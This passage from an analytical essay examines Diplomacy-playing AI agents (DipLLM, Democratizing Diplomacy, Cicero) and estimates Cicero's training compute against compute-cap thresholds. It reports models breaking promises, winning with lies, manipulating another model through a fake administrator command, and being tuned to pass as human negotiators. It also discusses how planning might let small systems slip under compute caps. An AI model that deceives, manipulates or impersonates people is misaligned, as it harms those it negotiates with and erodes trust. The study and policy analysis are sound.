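The theory behind DipLLM is weaker for a game with seven players. Xu and colleagues proved that their method approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, then argued that such results often carry over to games with more players. The original DORA study is among the works they cite for this, but its seven-player results suggest the opposite. DipLLM's anchor, DipNet, imitates people, which may help DipLLM avoid DORA's difficulties with unfamiliar partners, but only games with people could confirm that.

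### General models that negotiate

*Democratizing Diplomacy* examined what language models can do in the full game without special training. Its software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and lets the models exchange messages before they write their orders. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and the games ended no later than the game year 1925.

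The scoring differs from Cicero's:

score = years survived + final supply centres + years left after an outright win

The published scores fit a count of years that starts in 1900. Surviving until 1925 with six centres would then be worth 25 + 6 = 31 points, and winning with 18 centres in 1915 would be worth 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Some of the average scores were:

| Model | Score (± reported error) |
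|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Mistral-Small (24 billion) | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The study suggests that strategic reasoning may level off at a fairly small model size, because the models differ less here than on many language tests. The scoring can explain much of this narrow gap. A model gets 25 points for surviving, which is most of Mistral-Small's total. If both models survived every game, o3 earned about 16 points from centres and early wins, and Mistral-Small earned about 6. Larger models therefore seem to have had a substantial advantage.

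The models also made basic mistakes. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid, even though the models had a list of legal moves. Smaller models often left their units still. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small gave hold orders 58.9% of the time. This fell to 24.1% after the researchers rewrote the instructions, insisting that it attack.

The new instructions also raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games out of ten to nine. Ten games is a small sample, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Some of the weakness of small models therefore came from how the researchers had asked them to play, and a single score can underestimate what a model can do.

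#### Promises

To measure how often models kept their word, the researchers had GPT-4o find promises in France's messages and compare them with its next orders. They did this for four models, with eight games each:

| Type of promise | Broken by Mistral-Small | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 29% | 19–49% |
| Not to interfere | 23% | 10–30% |
| To attack together | 78% | 60–78% |
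| To support a unit | 76% | 66–76% |

Overall, the models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Mistral-Small broke about 46%, an average of the table's figures weighted by how often it made each type of promise.

Some of these broken promises must have been failed attempts to keep them, because the promises the models broke most often were also the hardest to carry out. The models were bad at writing support orders, but they could keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing. The study describes the broken promises as betrayals that follow a strategic pattern, since the models kept the promises that required them to give up the least, but its figures are weak evidence of premeditated deception.

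The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of error. The researchers checked it by running it three times with different settings on 50 messages, and the runs agreed only moderately after correcting for chance. This check didn't test whether GPT-4o's judgments were correct. For these reasons, and because the studies of Cicero counted broken commitments per message, the results can't show whether Cicero was more or less reliable than these models.

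#### Persuasion

A separate experiment put a model in charge of Turkey, with all six other countries, played by Mistral-Small, as its enemies. The model had one round of messages to improve these relationships, using a method the researchers had chosen. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A command from a fake administrator was about as successful as the best of the other methods, but it improved relationships by more than twice as much.

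This shows that one model can manipulate another, but it is poor evidence that a model can manipulate people, because a human player would probably not take seriously a message claiming to be a compulsory command. The experiment also counted it as a success when a country changed how it described its relationship with Turkey, even if its orders did not change.

Good relationships with other players may have held back o3, the strongest model. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages, but by only 0.65 points in games with them, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that o3 tended not to take territory from its allies, but they did not test this directly.

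### Sounding like a human negotiator

In their 2025 study of negotiation tactics, Li and colleagues also compared how models and people write. They took 1,000 conversations from human games on webDiplomacy and had three models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, write the next reply. A fourth model then labelled each reply using the eight tactics from their analysis of human games.

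For each writer, this gave a list of eight numbers, the average rate of each tactic per sentence. The researchers compared the model's list m with the human list h in two ways:

- *Straight-line distance:* the square root of Σ (m − h)², summed over the eight tactics.
- *Cosine distance:* 1 − Σ m × h ÷ (length of m × length of h), where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares.

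The second measure, cosine distance, compares the mix of tactics and ignores how often the writer uses them overall. Suppose people discuss moves at a rate of 0.4 per sentence and build rapport at a rate of 0.2. A model with rates of 0.2 and 0.1 would have a cosine distance of zero from them, although it uses both tactics half as often. Its straight-line distance would be 0.22.

The 24-billion-parameter model came closest to the human pattern. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason about mathematics and code was furthest from it, and differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models had trouble matching how people reassure an ally or share personal thoughts.

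Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from periods in which the sender had gained supply centres. This moved all three closer to human style, particularly in building rapport, paying compliments and apologising. The researchers reported improvements in cosine distance of only 2.2% for the reasoning model and 0.7% for the largest one.

The models did not play any games, so the study doesn't show whether a more human style would help them win. It might not, because a model that copies a successful player's messages does not automatically get that player's allies. The results suggest that small models can learn to sound more like human negotiators from a fairly modest number of examples, which is useful for an agent meant to pass as a person.

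### Recognising an offer that is too good to be true

Cicero's value function has proved useful apart from the rest of the agent, in the lie detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built in 2025. Suppose Austria offers Italy a joint attack, and the value function gives these expected scores:

| What Italy does | What Austria does | Italy's score | Austria's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer | Keeps its promise | 20% | – |
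| Keeps to its own plan | Keeps its promise | 17% | – |
| Accepts the offer | Betrays Italy | 11% | 19% |
| Keeps to its own plan | Betrays Italy | – | 14% |

The detector calculates three differences. The *bait* is what Italy gains by accepting an honest offer, here 20 − 17 = 3 points. The *switch* is what it loses if Austria betrays it, 20 − 11 = 9 points. The *edge* is what Austria gains if Italy falls for the trick, 19 − 14 = 5 points.

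For comparison, the researchers gave Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, a summary of the board and the orders that Cicero expected the sender to give, and had it judge the same 1,000 messages on which they had tested the detector. Llama flagged 45.5% of the messages as deceptive. Only 9.5% of those were lies, compared with 8% of all the messages, so flagging messages at random would have been almost as precise. One problem was that Llama treated almost any difference from Cicero's predicted orders as a sign of lying, although players often have several reasonable moves.

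By contrast, 19 of the detector's 20 flags were correct, but the sample is so small that its true accuracy could be well below 95%. Its one mistake was flagging an offer from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. On a larger set of games from Meta, human reviewers agreed with 73% of its flags. The reviewers checked whether the sender's orders matched the promise, so this figure measures broken commitments rather than premeditated deception.

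Here a small specialised network supplied the judgement that a much larger general model lacked, much as Cicero's planner did for its language model. The detector still caught only 24% of lies, or 30% when its translations of the messages were corrected by hand. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it only on recorded games and have not yet given its warnings to people while they negotiate.

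## Cicero's computing needs and the case for compute limits

Judging from the published details of its hardware, Meta appears to have trained Cicero with about 2 to 5 × 10²² FLOP, including self-play. That is at most one ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of today's largest models. It is also far below the thresholds in European and Californian law, and even a strict draft treaty would have allowed it. Cicero is therefore a natural example for anyone who thinks compute limits would miss systems that can manipulate people. But it also needed things that computing alone doesn't provide, and most of them are hard to find outside a board game.

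### The whole system

The usual figure of 2.7 billion parameters covers only the model that wrote Cicero's messages. Bakhtin and colleagues' published list of models includes about 22 trained networks that ran during a game. Most were versions of BART-large, which has about 400 million parameters. The chips were Nvidia V100s. A *step* is one round of adjusting a network's parameters.

| Part of Cicero | Networks | Parameters | Training hardware |
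|---|---|---|---|
| Message writer | 1 | 2.7 billion | 256 chips, 100,000 steps |
| Anchor policy, which predicts moves from conversations | 1 | 0.4 billion | 128 chips, 250,000 steps |
| Model of which moves people tend to discuss | 1 | 0.4 billion | 128 chips, 250,000 steps |
| Nonsense classifiers | 16 | 6.4 billion in total | Not published |
| Model that decided whether to write | 1 | 0.4 billion | Not published |
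| Self-play policy and value networks | 2 | About 0.02 billion | Not published |

Cicero had about 10 billion parameters in total, nearly four times the figure usually cited. The classifiers that detected nonsensical messages had more than twice as many parameters as the model that wrote them. Meta also trained several models that it did not use during games, including the one that labelled messages with intents.

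### Estimating the training compute

A common rule for language models is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

Shuster and colleagues trained R2C2, the general language model that Meta turned into Cicero's message writer, on about 100 billion tokens of general text. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the rule gives 6 × 2.7 billion × 100 billion, or about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is probably much too low, because the training data also included 1.5 billion examples of unpublished length from Reddit discussions, and the training may have repeated some of the text.

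The hardware offers another way to estimate the total. Shuster and colleagues used 128 V100s for about 25 days, or 3,200 chip-days. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives each V100 a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and notes that large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the peak. At 30%, the calculation is:

3,200 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 × 10²² FLOP

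At 50%, the result is 1.7 × 10²². Even the lower figure is six times the estimate based on 100 billion tokens, and would mean that R2C2 processed about 640 billion tokens in total during training. That is plausible, since it comes to about 1.3 million tokens for each of the 500,000 training steps.

Epoch AI normally prefers to count operations from the model and its data, because hardware estimates depend on a guess about how busy the chips were. Here the token count is the bigger unknown, so the hardware estimate is safer. Its main weakness is that it uses the V100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 125 trillion operations per second. Shuster and colleagues didn't report which number format they used, and a V100 is several times slower with 32-bit numbers.

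The later training is harder to estimate because Bakhtin and colleagues gave the number of chips and steps, but not how long the runs took or how many examples each step used. The message writer could read up to 2,048 tokens per example. If each of the 256 chips handled one example per step, training covered 25.6 million examples, or about two passes through the 12.9 million messages. The rule then gives at most 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 3.4 × 10²¹ with four examples per chip. The same assumptions give 1.6 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each of the three models that predict moves, including the one that labelled the data.

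If training a classifier took about as much compute as training one of those models, the 16 classifiers together would have needed 2 to 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, allowing for the shorter inputs that four of them used. Training the classifiers to catch nonsense may therefore have taken more compute than training R2C2 to write about Diplomacy.

The self-play networks were tiny but had to play an enormous number of games. For the two-player version of the earlier agent DORA, Bakhtin and colleagues used 192 V100 GPUs. Four trained the networks, and the other 188 played the games used for training. At 30% of peak speed, 192 of these chips perform about 6 × 10²⁰ operations a day. If Cicero's self-play used as many chips for one to four weeks, it took 4 × 10²¹ to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. This estimate may be too high, since small networks often leave a chip partly idle.

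Learning from human games without self-play took much less compute. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the imitation network for Diplodocus, which was about the same size, for 390 rounds of 270 batches, with 16,000 positions per batch. With 89 inputs per position and about 12 million parameters, that comes to only about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Training | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| R2C2 | 10–17 × 10²¹ |
| Teaching R2C2 to write Diplomacy messages | 0.9–3.4 × 10²¹ |
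| Three models that predict moves | 0.5–1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 16 classifiers | 2–8 × 10²¹ |
| Imitation network without dialogue | About 0.01 × 10²¹ |
| Self-play | 4–17 × 10²¹ |
| **Total** | **About 18–48 × 10²¹** |

The total leaves out failed experiments, a few smaller models and the original training of BART-large, which might add a few times 10²¹. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, because the classifier and self-play figures are based on comparisons with other models. Even three times the highest figure would be only about 1.4 × 10²³.

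### Computing during a game

Cicero ran as seven copies in parallel, six for conversations and one for orders. Bakhtin and colleagues gave each copy a machine with eight V100s, which makes 56 chips. If all of them had worked at peak speed for the full 72 hours of league play, they would have performed:

56 chips × 125 trillion × 259,200 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

The real number was probably much lower, since the machines spent some of their time waiting for messages. Even the maximum is less than a fifth of the compute used to train R2C2. The maximum works out to 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per game, so Cicero would have had to play at least 230 games to use as much compute as R2C2's training.

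A limit on training compute would not count any of this, and a limit on hardware might not either. By raw speed, eight V100s roughly equal one H100, a newer Nvidia chip that policy proposals often use as a unit. A full game of Cicero therefore needed the equivalent of about seven H100s. The system could also run on one machine, so a single H100 might be enough for a negotiation slower than the league's five-minute turns.

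Large numbers of copies would be easier to notice. A thousand Ciceros playing at league speed would need about 7,000 H100s to negotiate with 6,000 people at once. At Cicero's level of efficiency, hardware limits could therefore restrict large-scale manipulation, though they couldn't stop someone from running a few copies.

### Where the thresholds are

The strictest thresholds here come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the draft treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The treaty would also prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. The rules for computing clusters would start at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

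Existing laws set much higher thresholds and don't ban the models that exceed them. In a reply to MIRI's explanation of its figures, a reader pointed out that the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above the threshold | Threshold as a multiple of Cicero's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² | Monitoring | 0.2–0.5 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | 20–50 |
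| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer has extra safety duties | 200–500 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a "frontier model", and its developer has to publish safety information and report serious incidents | 2,000–5,000 |

These rules mostly count the compute used to train a single model, which suits a chatbot better than a system of 22 networks. Cicero's largest network took about 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP, including R2C2's original training, so inspectors would probably have monitored it under the treaty. Its other networks would each have been below the monitoring threshold, except possibly the self-play networks. The EU threshold would not have applied to Cicero even with a thousand times the compute, because it covers general-purpose models and Cicero could only play Diplomacy.

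The 128 V100s used for R2C2 had almost exactly the raw speed of 16 H100s, so even the treaty's rule for clusters would only just have covered them. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of that size.

MIRI gives a practical reason for regulating compute: developers can count operations before training a model, but they can measure its abilities only afterward, when it may be too late. MIRI didn't set its limits with systems like Cicero in mind. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would need, so MIRI chose limits well below what the leading models of the time had used. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI calls its choice of limit a gamble, and estimated that a run at the 10²⁴ limit would cost around a million dollars.

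Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as large-scale above 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that some regulatory frameworks also use. Even that is two to five times Cicero's estimated total. Epoch AI has also identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so that threshold was already affecting many more than a few record-breaking models.

### Planning as a substitute for size

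Noam Brown, one of Cicero's lead researchers, has long argued that a program can become much stronger by computing more before it acts, without becoming larger. Brown first worked on poker, and in his Stanford lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that the annual competition between poker programs turned into a race to build larger models. In 2015, a program from Brown's university played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by a clear margin. His next program, Libratus, planned ahead during the hand and beat top professionals.

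Shortly after Cicero came out, Brown said on a podcast by the AI company Imbue (2023) that language-model research focused on larger models and longer training, while the computing used for each answer stayed fixed. Reasoning models later changed this by working through a problem at length before answering. According to the show notes for Latent Space's interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, extra computing at this stage is worth a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in model size.

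If that exchange rate held for a model like R2C2, it would be a serious problem for limits on training compute. Suppose a developer wants the benefit of a model 1,000 times larger, trained on the same text:

| | Larger model | Small model with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.7 trillion | 2.7 billion |
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Attempts at each message | 1 | 1,000 |
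| Compute for a 100-token message | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The last row uses two operations per parameter for each token, since the model is no longer learning. Both systems need the same amount of compute to run, and each message would take an H100 about half a second at peak speed. But the larger model reaches the EU threshold, while the small one is only at the level where monitoring would start under MIRI's treaty.

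The example assumes that the developer can tell which of the 1,000 attempts is best. Cicero could do this for moves with its value function. For messages, it had only the value filter, which did not account for effects beyond the current turn's moves.

Planning also worked much better after self-play training. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with the earlier agent Diplodocus by replacing an ordinary search method with the one that Cicero later used. The change brought a large improvement with networks that had learned through self-play with the same method, but little with networks that only imitated people. Cicero's planner therefore didn't simply replace training compute, because some of its strength came from the self-play before the league. That self-play may have taken as much compute as R2C2.

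A related experiment shows that tools can also make up for a model's small size. Shuster and colleagues gave R2C2 access to internet search and asked it to continue texts about recent news. Human judges found false statements in 42% of its continuations, compared with 62% for GPT-3, a model about 65 times larger. The test favoured R2C2 because GPT-3 couldn't search, but in practice people do give small models such tools.

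Nobody has tried replacing Cicero's planner with a larger language model while keeping everything else the same, so it isn't clear how much larger the model would have to be to play as well without the planner. Meta's simulated games show that planning mattered a great deal in Diplomacy, but they don't show that planning could substitute for model size in persuasion.

### Why a cap might miss systems like Cicero

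If regulators want to stop systems that can negotiate with people and mislead them, as Cicero did, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is at least 20 times too high, and the thresholds in existing law are hundreds or thousands of times too high.

The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate MIRI cites. MIRI adds that recent data suggest a faster decline. At the estimated rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 81 in the four years since Cicero. If the trend applies to small models, a developer could now train the equivalent of R2C2 with about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is far below any threshold in the table and would take roughly five days on a single H100 at 30% of peak speed.

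Most developers wouldn't need to train a language model from scratch, since they can download one. Fine-tuning R2C2 to write Diplomacy messages took perhaps 1 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about two to eight days. California's law counts fine-tuning toward a model's total training compute, but this matters only if the original model was near the threshold.

Compute caps may also do little to slow the research that makes small systems better. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop each of 36 technical improvements used in two leading models. For the improvements that required substantial resources, the amount doubled every year, but the results suggest that caps alone would not dramatically slow this kind of innovation. Planning methods like Cicero's may also be hard to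 slow with caps, because researchers can test them on small networks.

Small agents have since beaten champions at Stratego and Generals.io, which strengthens this argument for planning but not for manipulation.

### Why a cap might still limit general agents

Although Cicero used little compute, a few dozen chips would not be enough to build a similar negotiator for business or politics. Its developers also had four other resources that would be difficult to replace.

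Cicero learned from millions of human messages and from records of what the players did after each conversation. Ordinary internet text rarely comes with such records. A company with years of sales chats and records of who bought what might have comparable data, but a newcomer would not, and neither would anyone interested in rare events such as peace talks.

Diplomacy's rules fix the result of every set of orders, which gave Cicero a perfect simulator. Each time it made a complete plan, it could simulate 1,536 turns, 256 for each opponent. A program planning a merger or an election campaign can't test its plans this way, because no rulebook determines how people and markets will respond.

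In Diplomacy, a program can list every legal order for a unit, and the final score shows exactly how well each player has done. In most real negotiations, the parties can invent new options and may disagree about what counts as success.

Experts labelled 3,267 messages from 21 games to tune and test the nonsense filter alone. This work, like the sample messages and the rules for when to speak, made Cicero better at Diplomacy, but most of it would be useless for any other task.

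General language models avoid most of these requirements. The models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* made many mistakes, but they played without special training and could also write software or answer medical questions. If that flexibility depends on large amounts of training compute, a cap could limit it while leaving specialised systems legal.

Brown's account of reasoning models gives this argument some support. According to Latent Space, Brown thinks reasoning of this kind became possible only after GPT-4, which took vastly more compute to train than Cicero. Extra thinking may help only once training has made a model capable enough to reason usefully. In that case, planning supplements training compute instead of replacing it, and a cap on training would also limit what planning could achieve.

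A cap gets looser over time, which weakens this argument. Once researchers learn to build a general reasoning model, they can often make smaller ones that reason too. One example is the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model in Li and colleagues' study of negotiation. We can't tell from Cicero how long a cap would work, because it was never a general agent.

### Which limits would help

For narrow systems that mislead people, rules about use make more sense than limits on training. A duty to identify AI systems would have applied to Cicero however much compute it used. Bakhtin and colleagues cite a 2018 California law of this kind, but it covers only commercial and political uses, so it wouldn't have protected people playing a board game. The EU AI Act has a broader disclosure rule, which doesn't depend on a model's size. Regulators could also require developers to test whether an agent keeps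 its promises and to record its plans as well as its messages.

Disclosure also has limits. The players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games knew that some of their opponents were programs, and Cicero still finished first in most games. Knowing that an AI is playing may make people more careful about trusting it, but it doesn't remove the AI's advantage in planning.

Some people have suggested allowing AI tools while banning autonomous agents. Whether such a ban would cover Cicero depends on how Cicero is used and how the ban defines an agent. In the league, it sent messages and submitted orders without asking anyone, so it was clearly an agent. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, it only advised human players, so it was a tool. A ban on general-purpose agents would have allowed Cicero in both roles. A ban on all autonomous agents would have covered it in the league, but would also have covered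 the programs that play chess online.

For general agents, a cap on training is easier to defend if it includes the computing that produces training data and falls as methods improve. A rule that counted only the chips that adjusted DORA's networks would have missed 98% of the chips used for self-play. To offset a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and 1.2 × 10²² after four. The limit after four years would be roughly what R2C2 took in 2022, and would apply to a great deal of ordinary research.

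*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty whose main provision is a worldwide ban above a set amount of compute. MIRI's full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine a cap with tracking of AI chips and restrictions on dangerous research, under a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI expects that monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods that existed before the treaty. This might slow the fall in compute requirements, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building another Cicero, since Meta has already published the methods and the code.

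Limits on the compute used to run AI systems would address planning more directly, but setting them involves a difficult trade-off. A limit low enough to stop one Cicero would have to cover a single machine with eight old chips, equivalent to about one H100. A higher limit could restrict companies that run thousands of agents, but would still allow a small group to use a single agent against a few chosen people.
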